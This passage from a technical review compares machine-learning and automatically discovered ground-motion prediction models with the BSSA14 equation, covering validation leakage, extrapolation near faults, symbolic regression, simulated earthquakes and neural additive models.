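Sedaghati and Pezeshk trained a neural network and three other models on the same 14,518 recordings, then averaged the four with equal weights. Two of the others, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, predict with a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves centred on training recordings. The third, a random forest, uses many decision trees, each of which sorts the recordings into groups by magnitude, distance and the other inputs. A group could contain as few as six recordings. For a new site, the forest predicts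 the average of the groups that the site falls into.

The published tau, phi and sigma describe the average of all four models, not the network alone. For PGA, they compare with BSSA14 on rock within 100 km as follows.

| Model | Tau | Phi | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four methods, all magnitudes | 0.302 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| BSSA14, magnitude 4.5 and below | 0.398 | 0.695 | 0.801 |
| BSSA14, magnitude 5.5 and above | 0.348 | 0.495 | 0.605 |

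Sedaghati and Pezeshk compared their sigma with those of all five NGA-West2 equations. Theirs was lower at magnitudes 4 and 5. At magnitudes 6 and 7 it was higher for periods below one second and lower for longer ones. The short-period pattern is weak evidence of which model predicts better, because a single sigma for all magnitudes is always too low for small earthquakes and too high for large ones. The lower values at long periods may be a real but slight gain. All these figures come from recordings the models were trained on, since the final versions used the whole data set.

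A better test uses two earthquakes from outside the database, the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019 in California and the magnitude 7.8 earthquake of 2023 in Turkey. Sedaghati and Pezeshk collected 763 recordings of the Ridgecrest earthquake and 250 of the Turkish one, and used those within 300 km. The table gives the root mean square errors in natural log units, converted from their mean squared errors.

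| Measure and earthquake | BSSA14 | Network | Random forest | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGA, Turkey | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| PGA, Ridgecrest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 s, Turkey | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 s, Ridgecrest | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1 s, Turkey | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 1 s, Ridgecrest | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 s, Turkey | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
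| 3 s, Ridgecrest | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| All eight rows | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The network alone was slightly worse than BSSA14 overall and beat it in two of eight rows. The average of the four methods was about 2% better. Neither difference means much, because all recordings of an earthquake share one offset, with a typical size of 0.3, and there were only two earthquakes. Still, the results showed no visible handicap from either having BSSA14's fixed terms or lacking them.

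The models differ most where there are the fewest recordings. The four methods give widely different PGA within 10 km of the fault, and for magnitude 4.5 the data include nothing closer than 8 km. *Ground-Motion Modeling as an Image Processing Task* (Lilienkamp, von Specht and colleagues, 2022) explains that a network has no physical constraints outside the range of its training data. An equation can also be wrong there, but its developers can check the extrapolation against simulations, as the BSSA14 team did.

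### Why held-out recordings can mislead

The random forest did best in the first test but worst on the two new earthquakes. For the first test, Sedaghati and Pezeshk set aside a fifth of the recordings, chosen so that their magnitudes, distances and site conditions resembled the rest. The forest's typical error on these recordings was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the network.

Sedaghati and Pezeshk do not mention keeping each earthquake's recordings together when splitting the data, and splitting them up could explain the reversal. Every recording of one earthquake has the same magnitude and the same depth to the top of the rupture, and with only 285 earthquakes, that combination is often unique to one event. A flexible model can therefore learn that a particular earthquake shook 35% harder than usual, which helps it predict that earthquake's remaining recordings but not those of a new earthquake.

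The apparent gain can be large. Sedaghati and Pezeshk divide phi for PGA into a station component of 0.437 and a remainder of 0.483. A model that had memorised every earthquake's offset would appear to have a sigma of 0.65 instead of 0.73. If it had also memorised the stations' offsets, its sigma would appear to be 0.48, but its predictions for a new earthquake at a new site would be no better.

A network can use VS30 almost as a station label when few stations share the same value. Okazaki, Morikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Site Generalization Performance of Ground Motion Models*, found that deep networks with many site inputs predicted well at stations in their training data and badly at new ones. Holding out whole earthquakes does not reveal this problem, because the same stations recorded both the training and test earthquakes. They concluded that the test set must consist of stations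 the model has never used.

Holding out both earthquakes and stations wastes data. If every station recorded every earthquake and an analyst withheld a fifth of each, 64% of the recordings would be available for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% would be unusable because they pair a training earthquake with a test station or the reverse. To save data, Lilienkamp and colleagues divide the stations into groups, train a separate network with each group left out, and average the networks. They call this a compromise because the averaged model has used every station.

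A fair comparison also requires refitting the equation to the new model's training data and giving both models the same inputs. An equation from another region or decade may have the right form but the wrong constants, which a few minutes of regression would correct. Without refitting, the difference in error reflects any error in the constants as well as the accuracy lost by using a formula.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

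*Development of ann-based data-driven ground motion model for Azerbaijan* (2025) compares a network with two versions of a Soviet-era equation from 1979. One version predicted too much PGA and the other too little. The network was nearly unbiased on 268 validation recordings but accounted for only 46% of the variance. It uses only magnitude and distance but has three hidden layers, of 32, 32 and 16 nodes, and a total of 1,697 weights and constants. The project's main data set had 500 recordings. A refitted equation with four coefficients might have done as well, but the study compared the network with the equation's 1979 coefficients.

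In Italy, the reported gain was much larger. In *A ground motion prediction model for the Italian region*, Dai, Wang and colleagues trained sets of boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of those before it, on 31,554 recordings. Their error was 0.225 in base-10 logarithms (0.52 in natural logs), against 0.463 (1.07) for an equation from 2017. But the trees had ten inputs, including the coordinates of both the earthquake and the station, and Dai and colleagues split the data by recording. Coordinates identify stations and earthquakes even more reliably than VS30 and magnitude do, so the trees may have learned the offsets of both. A model that had done so would be expected to have an error near 0.5 in natural logs. The equation's PGA predictions were most often about 50% too high, a bias that refitting would have removed. Dai and colleagues also showed predictions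 for one earthquake that they had excluded entirely, but only as spectra at individual stations.

Using a station's history is a legitimate advantage when forecasting shaking at that station. An engineer with a new building site has no such history, and the equation in the comparison could not have used one anyway.

Taya, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models and Recalibrated GMPEs for Ground-Motion Prediction*, trained a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees on Japanese recordings from 1997 to 2025. For PGA, they also recalibrated the coefficients of a 2018 equation on the same data. The random forest and the recalibrated equation performed comparably.

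| Comparison | Equation fitted to the same data? | Whole earthquakes held out? | Same inputs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2014 | Same archive, different selections | No | Nearly; the network also used depth | Similar sigmas |
| Ridgecrest and Turkey, 2023 | Same database, different selections | Yes, two | No; for example, only BSSA14 used fault type | Errors within about 2% |
| Azerbaijan, 2025 | No | Not specified | Not specified | Network less biased |
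| Italy, 2025 | No | No, apart from one example | No | Trees' error about half |
| Japan, 2026 | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Comparable |

No row meets all the conditions, but together the rows show that the gain is large where the equation was at the greatest disadvantage and nearly vanishes where both models were fitted to similar data.

### A network written as a formula

A small network can itself be written out as an equation. The GEM Foundation publishes code for Derras, Bard and Cotton's network that includes every weight, and the weights fit in a small table.

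The network has five inputs: Joyner-Boore distance, magnitude, VS30, the depth at which the earthquake began, and fault type. The code first rescales each to run from −1 to 1 over a fixed range. For distance and magnitude,

*x*₁ = 2 log₁₀(RJB/0.1) / log₁₀(547/0.1) − 1 and *x*₂ = (*M* − 5.6)/2

Each of the five nodes passes its weighted total through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If *n*₁ to *n*₅ are the results, then with PGA in g,

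ln PGA = −5.24 − 2.47 *n*₁ + 1.16 *n*₂ + 0.50 *n*₃ + 0.35 *n*₄ − 0.09 *n*₅

The last column of the table gives each node's value for a magnitude 6.5 strike-slip earthquake at 10 km, with a depth of 10 km and a VS30 of 760 m/s.

| Node | Distance | Magnitude | VS30 | Depth | Fault type | Constant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −1.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −1.27 | −0.91 |
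| 2 | −1.91 | −0.54 | −0.71 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.78 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 4 | −0.69 | 0.44 | 0.78 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −1.61 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.42 | −0.78 |

Putting these values into the formula gives −1.67, or 0.19 g. BSSA14 gave 0.21 g for the same magnitude, distance and VS30.

The formula has 25 weights and five constants in the nodes, and five multipliers and a constant in the last step, for a total of 36 numbers. PGV and the 62 spectral periods use the same nodes and need only six new numbers each, so 414 numbers give the median for all 64 measures. BSSA14 has 2,889 coefficients for its 107 measures, including those for scatter. The network is already shorter than BSSA14, and shortening it further would not by itself make it more useful to an engineer.

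The network's formula lacks terms that can be interpreted separately. Node 5 responds almost entirely to VS30, but it can't be read as the site term for PGA because it raises the prediction on stiffer ground. The expected decrease comes mostly from node 2, which also contains much of the effect of distance. At 100 km, the network's log PGA falls by about 2.0 for each unit of ln *R*. The corresponding slope in BSSA14 is 1.56, of which geometric spreading accounts for 0.75 and anelastic attenuation for 0.81. The network's formula gives only the total. BSSA14's division may not be physically right, but an analyst can see it and dispute it.

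The formula does have limits, though not by design. Each node's output stays between −1 and 1, so the median PGA can never exceed 0.51 g. On rock at 10 km, the prediction rises from 0.11 g at magnitude 5.5 to 0.20 g at magnitude 7, then falls to 0.18 g at magnitude 8. The recommended range stops at magnitude 7, which excludes the decline, but the formula has no built-in warning for larger magnitudes.

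The network also has no coefficient to adjust for a new region. GEM Foundation's German version lets the user multiply every prediction by one factor, which changes the overall level but not the decay with distance. Sedaghati and Pezeshk's model has the same limitation. They could not use region as an input because 265 of their 285 earthquakes were Californian. They suggest that users study the residuals for their own region and then add path and site terms, which would attach part of an equation to the network.

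### Monotonic networks

The mildest restriction on a network fixes only the direction of an effect. A monotonic network can learn any curve for magnitude, for example, as long as the curve never turns downwards. Okazaki, Morikawa and colleagues imposed this restriction on some inputs in *Monotonic Neural Network for Ground-Motion Predictions to Avoid Overfitting to Recorded Sites*, to stop the network from memorising stations. Suppose a station with a VS30 of 412 m/s shakes unusually hard. An unrestricted network can put a narrow bump in its curve at 412. If predicted shaking may only fall as VS30 rises, the curve can't contain a bump, so the network has to treat most of the excess as scatter. The restricted network performed well at stations it had not been trained on.

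Restricting the signs of the weights is one of the oldest ways to build a monotonic network (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023, *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*). In the European network, a node raises the prediction as magnitude increases if its magnitude weight and its multiplier in the last step have the same sign. This is true of nodes 1, 3 and 4 but not of nodes 2 and 5. Node 2 is the main reason that predicted shaking declines above magnitude 7. Restricting the signs during training would prevent such a decline at any magnitude.

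This method depends on the function used in the nodes. Many modern networks replace the hyperbolic tangent with functions that keep rising instead of levelling off. Runje and Shankaranarayana note that with the usual functions of this kind, a network with restricted signs can approximate only convex curves, which bend upwards. Saturation with magnitude bends the other way, so such a network would fit it badly. They propose a construction that avoids this problem.

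The restriction can also rule out real effects. Okazaki and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot represent oversaturation. Sedaghati and Pezeshk's unrestricted average shows it. At short periods and within 5 km of the fault, the average predicts 3 to 7% less shaking for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake than for a magnitude 6.5. Nobody knows whether this effect is physical or results from too few recordings. Some simulations support oversaturation, which is partly why the BSSA14 team let the coefficient that controls it take either sign.

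Soft soil creates a similar conflict. In BSSA14, ground with a VS30 of 200 m/s amplifies PGA until the shaking on rock reaches about 0.49 g, and reduces it above that level. A network whose predictions must always fall as VS30 rises could not learn this reversal, even if many recordings showed it. Okazaki and colleagues present the monotonic network as a simple first remedy and call for more general methods.

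## Equations found by automated search: sparse regression and symbolic networks

A computer can also search the recordings directly for an equation, without anyone fixing its form in advance or interpreting a network afterwards. Earthquake engineers have done this since at least 2009, at first with genetic programming, which evolves formulas much as PySR does. *New Predictive Models for the Ratio of Strong Ground Motions* (Kermani, Jafarian and Baziar, 2009) used it to predict the ratio of PGV to PGA. *A hybrid computational approach to derive new ground-motion prediction equations* (Gandomi, Alavi and colleagues, 2011) combined it with least-squares fitting. The resulting equations are explicit, but some of the early ones are harder to read than BSSA14.

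*Ground motion predictive modelling based on genetic algorithms* (Yilmaz, 2011) reprints an equation that Cabalar and Cevik published for Turkey in 2009. It has only three inputs (magnitude, distance and VS30), but it has a ninth root inside a square inside a fifth power. Yilmaz's own equation, for PGA in south-west Turkey, has magnitude inside two sine functions, although no known process makes shaking oscillate as earthquakes get larger. The sines are there because sine was one of the four functions Yilmaz allowed the program to use.

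That search also had a lot of freedom for the amount of data. The program chose the functions, the inputs and up to 20 constants from 66 training recordings. The correlation between predicted and recorded PGA was 0.78 on those recordings and 0.75 on the full set of 92. Yilmaz had left out all recordings weaker than about 0.02 g. At long distances, this cutoff keeps only recordings of unusually strong shaking. The same bias led the BSSA14 team to discard distant recordings from older instruments.

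Kermani and colleagues had more data, 1,448 recordings of 60 earthquakes, and limited the size of the formulas. They searched separately for each fault type and got three equations with different terms, so comparing coefficients can't isolate the effect of fault type. They report an R² of about 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the ratio calculated from two existing equations. But their R² compares the errors with the squared ratios rather than with the spread around their average, so even a constant prediction would score well above zero.

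Later work tried to keep the formulas simple. Gandomi, Kashani and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral acceleration prediction using genetic programming based approaches*, searched for formulas that maximise accuracy and minimise complexity at the same time. They also made the structural period an input, so one formula covers the whole spectrum. Markič and Stankovski (2013), in *Developing Context-Free Grammars for Equation Discovery*, studied searches that build equations according to a grammar. A grammar might require that distance appear only inside a logarithm or as a simple multiple, which would rule out ninth roots. Güllü (2012), in *Prediction of peak ground acceleration by genetic expression programming and regression*, found that the better of the evolved models predicted reasonably well but still needed simpler forms, and recommended the method at least as a supplement to ordinary regression.

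### Choosing terms from a library

Chen and colleagues avoided strange formulas by restricting the algorithm to their library of candidate terms. The library covers magnitude, distance, VS30, fault type, and the depth at which shear-wave velocity reaches 1 km/s.

The set of candidate terms also includes ln(RJB + 10) and *M* ln(RJB + 10), from a published equation by Idriss. These terms make the predicted shaking level off close to the fault, an effect called saturation. Chen and colleagues added them by hand because there are few recordings near large ruptures, and they describe saturation as prior physical knowledge. The search could discard these terms, but it could not have found them itself, because no combination of the other candidates has a 10 inside the logarithm.

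The data were 15,175 recordings of 282 earthquakes at 2,655 stations in California, Japan and Taiwan. Magnitudes range from 2.99 to 7.62 and Joyner-Boore distances from about 1 to 398 km. About 71% of the recordings come from earthquakes below magnitude 5.

The algorithm, sequential threshold ridge regression, was first used to find differential equations from measurements. It first fits coefficients to all the candidate terms at once. Ridge regression minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients, with a weight of only 10⁻⁷ here. The algorithm then sets every coefficient smaller than a threshold to zero, refits the rest, and repeats. Unlike genetic programming, it makes no random choices, so a second run on the same data gives the same equation.

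A threshold makes sense only if the terms have similar scales. In the final PGA equation, the coefficient of distance is −0.005 and that of magnitude is 16, yet at the maximum distance of 398 km, the distance term lowers the prediction by a factor of seven. Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled the variables before fitting.

The threshold also determines how long the equation is. Chen and colleagues plotted the number of surviving terms against the threshold and picked a value where the number dropped sharply, because they wanted a short equation that did not underfit. However, the number of terms doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost with each deletion. A plot of the error on earthquakes left out of the fit would have measured this, and might have supported a longer or shorter equation.

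### The seven-term equation

The 2023 preprint gives this equation for PGA:

ln PGA = 16.101 *M* − 31.611 ln *M* − 0.871 *M*² − 2.335 ln(RJB + 10) + 0.185 *M* ln(RJB + 10) − 0.005 RJB − 0.543 ln *V*

Here *V* is VS30 divided by 1,500 m/s. The equation closely matches BSSA14 for small earthquakes when PGA is in cm/s² (981 cm/s² is 1 g), which confirms the units. The calculations below apply to the preprint. A journal version followed in 2024, and anyone who wants to use the equation should check the coefficients there.

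The equation is short, with seven fitted coefficients compared with 19 for the median in BSSA14. The researchers chose the other two constants, 10 and 1,500. Most of the terms look familiar. The two logarithms of distance correspond to geometric spreading, including its dependence on magnitude. The −0.005 term corresponds to anelastic attenuation, and the last term to the linear site effect.

The magnitude terms are less easy to interpret. This is the calculation for a magnitude 7 earthquake at 20 km, on ground with a VS30 of 760 m/s:

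| Part of the equation | Natural log |
|---|---|
| 16.101 *M* | +112.71 |
| −31.611 ln *M* | −61.51 |
| −0.871 *M*² | −42.68 |
| Sum of the three magnitude terms | +8.52 |
| Geometric spreading (two terms) | −3.54 |
| Anelastic attenuation | −0.10 |
| Site | +0.37 |
| Total | +5.25, or 0.19 g |

The first term alone would multiply the shaking by *e* to the power 113, and the next two cancel nearly all of it. Between magnitudes 3 and 7.6, the graphs of *M*, ln *M* and *M*² are all close to straight lines, so a regression can give them huge coefficients of opposite sign and still fit the data. A tiny ridge penalty does little to prevent this, and the threshold doesn't help because it removes only small coefficients. The individual coefficients have no meaning, but the sum of the three terms describes how shaking grows with magnitude at a fixed distance, apart from the small contribution of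 the spreading term.

The equation has no term for fault type, but the algorithm could have dropped it just because of how the type was coded, even if fault type matters. Chen and colleagues coded strike-slip as 1, normal as 2 and reverse as 3. A single coefficient multiplied by this code can only place normal earthquakes halfway between the other two types. It cannot represent the pattern in BSSA14, where normal earthquakes have the weakest shaking and the other two types are nearly equal.

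The distance terms again show how spreading trades off against anelastic attenuation, the absorption of energy by the rock. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, PGA falls by similar factors between 20 and 200 km, 22 in the seven-term equation and 24 in BSSA14. However, the anelastic term accounts for 29% of the decrease in log PGA in the seven-term equation and 46% in BSSA14.

### Scatter compared with BSSA14 and a network

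Chen and colleagues compared the new equation with BSSA14 and with a neural network that they trained themselves. They describe the scatter of the three models as similar. For PGA, the values they list for their own equation are all somewhat higher than those of BSSA14:

| Model and magnitude | Tau | Phi | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-term equation, 4.5 and below | 0.511 | 0.756 | 0.91 |
| BSSA14, 4.5 and below | 0.398 | 0.695 | 0.80 |
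| Seven-term equation, 5.5 and above | 0.392 | 0.576 | 0.70 |
| BSSA14, 5.5 and above | 0.348 | 0.495 | 0.61 |

Sigma is about 15% higher in both magnitude ranges. For the larger earthquakes, a typical recording differs from the median by a factor of 2.0 instead of 1.8. Part of this gap may come from the data. The BSSA14 values are for rock at moderate distances, and phi in that model increases at greater distances, while Chen and colleagues computed theirs from recordings at all distances and on all kinds of ground. The comparison therefore gives a rough upper estimate of how much the shorter form increases sigma.

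The preprint also states that tau is lower than in BSSA14 for small earthquakes, but the listed PGA values contradict this. For PGV, the new equation has a tau of 0.374 for small earthquakes and 0.438 for large ones. Its phi is 0.670 for small earthquakes and 0.547 for large ones.

The equation did slightly better than the neural network. Its tau was lower for both small and large earthquakes, and its phi was similar for PGA and lower for PGV. This suggests that the short equation missed little that a flexible model could have learned from these recordings, although a different network might have done better. Where the two models' curves agree, as they do on stiff ground, it is because both models were fitted to the same recordings, not because the equation was distilled from the network.

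### Withholding the nearest recordings

A ground-motion model has to work close to large ruptures, where data are scarce. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed all recordings from within 30 km, refitted both the equation and the network to the rest, and plotted what each predicted at the missing distances. The plots use a VS30 of 760 m/s and magnitudes 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The two models behaved alike at magnitudes 6 and 7. At magnitudes 4 and 5, the network's curve was nearly straight, while the equation's levelled off towards the fault, as seismologists expect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the equation extrapolates better and attribute this to the saturation terms in the library.

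The number 10 inside the logarithm explains most of this. For a magnitude 4 earthquake, the published equation predicts a PGA nine times as high at 1 km as at 30 km. Without the 10, and with the other coefficients unchanged, the ratio would be about 260. The 10 was in the library before any fitting, so removing the nearby recordings could not affect it. BSSA14 has a similar safeguard, the length *h*, which its developers estimated from the data separately for each period.

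So the test supports using prior knowledge where data are missing, but it is weak evidence for automatic discovery. Giving a network ln(RJB + 10) instead of distance as an input could have provided the same help. Chen and colleagues also judged the result by the shapes of the curves. They could have calculated each model's error on the withheld recordings, which they had, to check whether the levelling-off was the right size as well as the right shape.

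*Ground motion prediction using Physics-Informed Symbolic Learning (PISL)*, a later conference abstract by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), extended the method to spectral accelerations at periods from 0.01 to 10 seconds. They tested it on two earthquakes outside the training data, the Wenchuan earthquake in China and one in Turkey, and found its predictions comparable to those of established equations.

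### Checking the equation at its limits

Anyone can check how an explicit equation behaves at values its developers didn't plot. Chen and colleagues plotted curves for magnitudes 4 to 7, but their data extend to 7.62. The table compares their equation's predicted PGA at 20 km, on ground with a VS30 of 760 m/s, to BSSA14's strike-slip values.

| Magnitude | Seven-term equation | BSSA14 |
|---|---|---|
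| 4 | 0.0045 g | 0.0044 g |
| 5 | 0.028 g | 0.030 g |
| 6 | 0.11 g | 0.10 g |
| 7 | 0.19 g | 0.15 g |
| 7.6 | 0.16 g | 0.19 g |

From magnitude 4 to 6, the predictions of the seven-term equation and BSSA14 are within about 15% of each other. At magnitude 7, the seven-term equation's prediction is 30% higher. It then falls by 17% by magnitude 7.6, while BSSA14's rises by 28%. At magnitude 8, just outside the range of the data, the seven-term equation gives 0.11 g, the same as at magnitude 6.

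The turning point is easy to find with calculus. The change in ln PGA per unit of magnitude is

16.101 − 31.611/*M* − 1.742 *M* + 0.185 ln(RJB + 10)

and PGA is greatest where this equals zero. At 20 km that happens at magnitude 7.02. At 1 km it happens at 6.85, and at 100 km at 7.23. The decline therefore begins inside the range of the data, and it begins earliest close to the fault, where a large earthquake is most dangerous.

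BSSA14's source term also falls with magnitude, but its path term always more than offsets the fall. Here the path term grows too little to do so. Oversaturation may be real, but a 17% drop over 0.6 magnitude units at 20 km is large, and a few events may be causing it.

One reason to suspect this is how the regression weights earthquakes. It minimises the squared errors of all the recordings together, so an event with 300 recordings has 100 times the influence of an event with three. If one well-recorded large earthquake produced unusually weak shaking, it would pull down the whole upper end of the curve. The BSSA14 team avoided this by first estimating an average level for each earthquake. Chen and colleagues separated the earthquakes' offsets only afterwards, when they calculated tau. They noticed that these offsets increase for earthquakes above magnitude 7 and attributed the trend to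 sparse data. One would expect the same trend if the equation predicts too little shaking at those magnitudes.

The equation also does poorly on soft soil, because it multiplies PGA by 2.1 when VS30 falls from 760 to 200 m/s, however strong the shaking is. For the magnitude 6.5 earthquake at 10 km, it gives 0.28 g on the stiffer ground and 0.58 g on the soft soil. BSSA14, which has a nonlinear site term, gives 0.21 g and 0.28 g. Chen and colleagues also found that their predictions were too high at soft sites within 30 km, and suggested nonlinear soil behaviour as the cause. The search could not have corrected this, because the library had no term that depends on both VS30 and the strength of shaking.

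### A positive coefficient on distance

The equation for PGV has nine terms:

ln PGV = 8.986 *M* − 14.612 ln *M* − 0.507 *M*² − 2.914 ln(RJB + 10) + 0.245 *M* ln(RJB + 10) + 0.002 RJB − 7.491 *V* + 0.618 ln *V* + 4.094 *V*²

The coefficient of RJB is positive, the wrong sign for anelastic attenuation, but the total effect of distance still has the right sign. The change in ln PGV per kilometre is

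0.002 − (2.914 − 0.245 *M*)/(RJB + 10)

For magnitude 7 this is negative out to 590 km, and for magnitude 7.6 out to 516 km. Even if the coefficient were 0.0025 before rounding, the curve for magnitude 7.6 would not turn upwards until 411 km, still beyond the most distant recording.

But the positive term does matter at long distances. Between 200 and 398 km, predicted PGV for a magnitude 7 earthquake falls by 33%, and without this term it would fall by 55%. Chen and colleagues noticed that their PGV curve lies above those of BSSA14 and the neural network beyond 200 km, and they think this reflects a real effect. They argue that waves traveling along a boundary within the upper crust have lost most of their energy at these distances, so direct shear waves and waves that follow the base of the crust dominate at periods between 0.5 and 5 seconds and raise the PGV curve.

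Such a change in wave type could flatten the curve beyond 200 km, but the coefficient in the equation applies at every distance. The neural network is also evidence against this explanation, since it was trained on the same recordings, had no fixed distance term, and did not show the rise. A more likely cause is the trade-off between the two kinds of distance term. The logarithmic term fits a steep decrease near the fault, where the value of 10 was fixed in advance, and the linear term then offsets some of that decrease farther away.

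Together, the three site terms make PGV fall as the ground gets stiffer between 138 and 1,235 m/s, as it should, even though the coefficient of ln *V* is positive here and negative in the PGA equation. Below 138 m/s the trend reverses, so the softest soils get a lower prediction than slightly stiffer ones. Above 1,235 m/s the prediction rises again, by up to 9% at the stiffest site in the data. Requiring that predicted shaking only fall as VS30 rises, as in Okazaki and colleagues' monotonic network, would have excluded both reversals.

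None of these checks needed the recordings or the original program. Finding the same faults in a network would take a search through combinations of inputs, and the search would have to include magnitude 7.6. With the equation, the derivative gives the turning point at every distance. But the equation's short form did not prevent the faults, and checking only the signs of the coefficients would have missed the most serious one. It would also have flagged the distance coefficient for PGV, which is mostly harmless.

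### A network made of algebraic operations

Liu and colleagues later replaced the fixed library with a symbolic neural network, the physics-guided design mentioned earlier as lying between a direct fit and a structured network. The team overlaps with that of the 2023 preprint and adds Fabrice Cotton, who helped develop the European network of 2014.

The nodes of such a network apply different algebraic operations instead of one fixed curve. One might take the logarithm of its total, another might square its total, and another might multiply two totals together. A logarithm node with a weight of 1 on distance, a weight of 0 on magnitude and a constant of 10 calculates ln(RJB + 10), the term that Chen and colleagues had to write into their library. In the network, training can adjust these numbers. It could change the 10 to 7, or give magnitude a nonzero weight so that the near-source levelling-off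 depends on the size of the earthquake. A second layer could multiply the result by magnitude.

At first such a network is as unreadable as any other, since every input feeds every node. Sreenath and colleagues explain that L₀ regularization then prunes the unnecessary weights. The L₀ penalty is proportional to the number of weights that are not zero, so training minimises

squared error + *λ* × (number of non-zero weights)

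A larger *λ* gives a shorter equation. The ridge penalty, by contrast, depends on the size of the weights and tends to make them small without making them exactly zero. A count of nonzero weights jumps when a weight reaches zero and is otherwise flat, so it can't guide the small adjustments used in training. A common solution is to give each weight a gate that is open with some probability. Training adjusts these probabilities smoothly and penalises the expected number of open gates. After training, the weights with closed gates are removed, and the remaining operations can be written as an equation.

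Both this penalty and the threshold in the earlier method favour terms that improve predictions for many recordings. Suppose a term matters only for the 1% of recordings nearest to large ruptures, and that omitting it adds an error of 0.5 natural log units there, a factor of 1.65. The overall sigma would rise only from 0.70 to 0.702. Almost any preference for short equations would therefore remove the term, although a hazard analyst might consider it one of the most important.

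Liu and colleagues recognise this imbalance in the data and use physical guidance to keep the results consistent with established principles. They report that the resulting equations agree with what engineering seismologists expect, particularly at the magnitudes and distances where classical equations are well calibrated. The equations performed about as well as traditional methods, judging by residuals for PGA, PGV and spectral acceleration and a test on recordings of new events.

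A search over a large space of formulas was therefore about as accurate as the equations people had built by hand. This supports the older functional forms, since a method that did not start from them found nothing clearly better. The support is only partial because the physical guidance steered the search towards results that seismologists already accept. At large magnitudes and short distances, agreement with the classical equations would prove little, since they too rest on few recordings there. "Optimal" in the paper's title should be read as optimal for the chosen operations, penalty and guidance.

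The final equation is the trained network itself, so it matches the network exactly, but the method can't be used to explain a network that somebody else has already trained.

### Adding simulated earthquakes

Simulations are another way to deal with the shortage of large earthquakes. The CyberShake project calculates how waves from possible earthquakes in Southern California would travel through a model of the crust. In *Advancing ground-motion modeling through data fusion*, Liu, Cotton and colleagues (2025) used symbolic learning to obtain a candidate equation, then calibrated it separately with NGA-West2 recordings from Southern California, CyberShake simulations, and a mixture of both.

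The median predictions from the simulations were close to those from the recordings. Simulations could help the search methods described above by supplying many of the large, nearby earthquakes that the recordings lack. An equation that turns downwards above magnitude 7 because of a few unusual events would be easier to correct with such data, if the simulations are accurate at those magnitudes.

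In all three versions, the logarithmic residuals followed a bell curve, but the simulated shaking varied less than the recorded shaking, and the mixed model's sigma fell steadily as the share of simulations grew. Liu and colleagues conclude that the simulations reproduce average shaking but underestimate its variability and the most severe effects of the source and the site.

A lower sigma usually indicates a better model, but here it partly reflects the mix of recordings and simulations in the data. Suppose recordings have a sigma of 0.70, simulations have a sigma of 0.50, and both have the same median. Sigma would be 0.61 for a data set with equal numbers of each and 0.52 for one with 90% simulations. The calculated chance that shaking exceeds three times the median would fall from 5.8% with recordings alone to 1.8% with the 90% simulation data set, though the equation's median and the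 real ground would be the same.

*A machine learning approach to developing ground motion models* reports a more favourable result for an earlier neural network trained on CyberShake simulations, whose total variability was similar to that of the NGA-West2 equations in both size and trend with period. Liu and colleagues' result may differ because they used the latest generation of simulations, or because the two studies selected different earthquakes and sites. Until this is settled, a cautious analyst could use both simulations and recordings for the median and take sigma from the recordings alone.

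## Networks arranged as the terms of an equation

A network can keep the layout of a ground-motion equation and still learn the shape of each term from recordings. Statisticians call a sum of one-input curves a generalized additive model, and a neural additive model is one whose curves are small neural networks. Sreenath and colleagues built such a model for shallow crustal earthquakes. They revised it substantially before publishing it in the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Machine Learning and Computation*, and the differences between the first and published versions help to show the drawbacks of the additive form.

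### One small network per physical effect

The data are 20,998 recordings of 962 earthquakes at 3,970 stations, with magnitudes from 3.3 to 7.9 and rupture distances up to 300 km. The team replaced the Turkish, Italian and New Zealand parts of NGA-West2 with larger national databases, so 42% of the recordings come from Turkey and 19% from California, compared with about 71% from California in NGA-West2.

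The network has nine sub-networks, and its prediction of log shaking is the sum of their outputs and a constant.

| Input to the sub-network | Effect it represents |
|---|---|
| *M* | Growth of shaking with magnitude |
| *M* and fault type | Style of faulting |
| ln *R*, where *R* is rupture distance | Geometric spreading |
| *R* | Anelastic attenuation |
| *M* × ln *R* | Saturation, and slower decay for large earthquakes |
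| ln VS30 | Site stiffness |
| Depth to the top of the rupture | Source depth |
| ln *Z*₁, where *Z*₁ is the depth at which shear waves reach 1 km/s | Basin depth |
| Region | A fixed offset for each region |

Each sub-network has 27 outputs, one for each intensity measure. An analyst can reproduce any prediction by adding values read from plots of these outputs. During training, monotonic constraints stop the curves for magnitude, distance, site stiffness and rupture depth from changing direction.

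The product *M* × ln *R* allows only a limited interaction between magnitude and distance. A magnitude 4 earthquake at 100 km and a magnitude 8 earthquake at 10 km have the same product, 18.4, so this sub-network's contribution is the same for both.

The only other interaction possible is between magnitude and fault type. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) describes a way to measure what a model loses by excluding interactions. The method swaps one input between two cases, then subtracts the sum of the predictions for the swapped cases from the sum for the original cases. The result is zero for every pair of cases and every input if and only if the model is additive.

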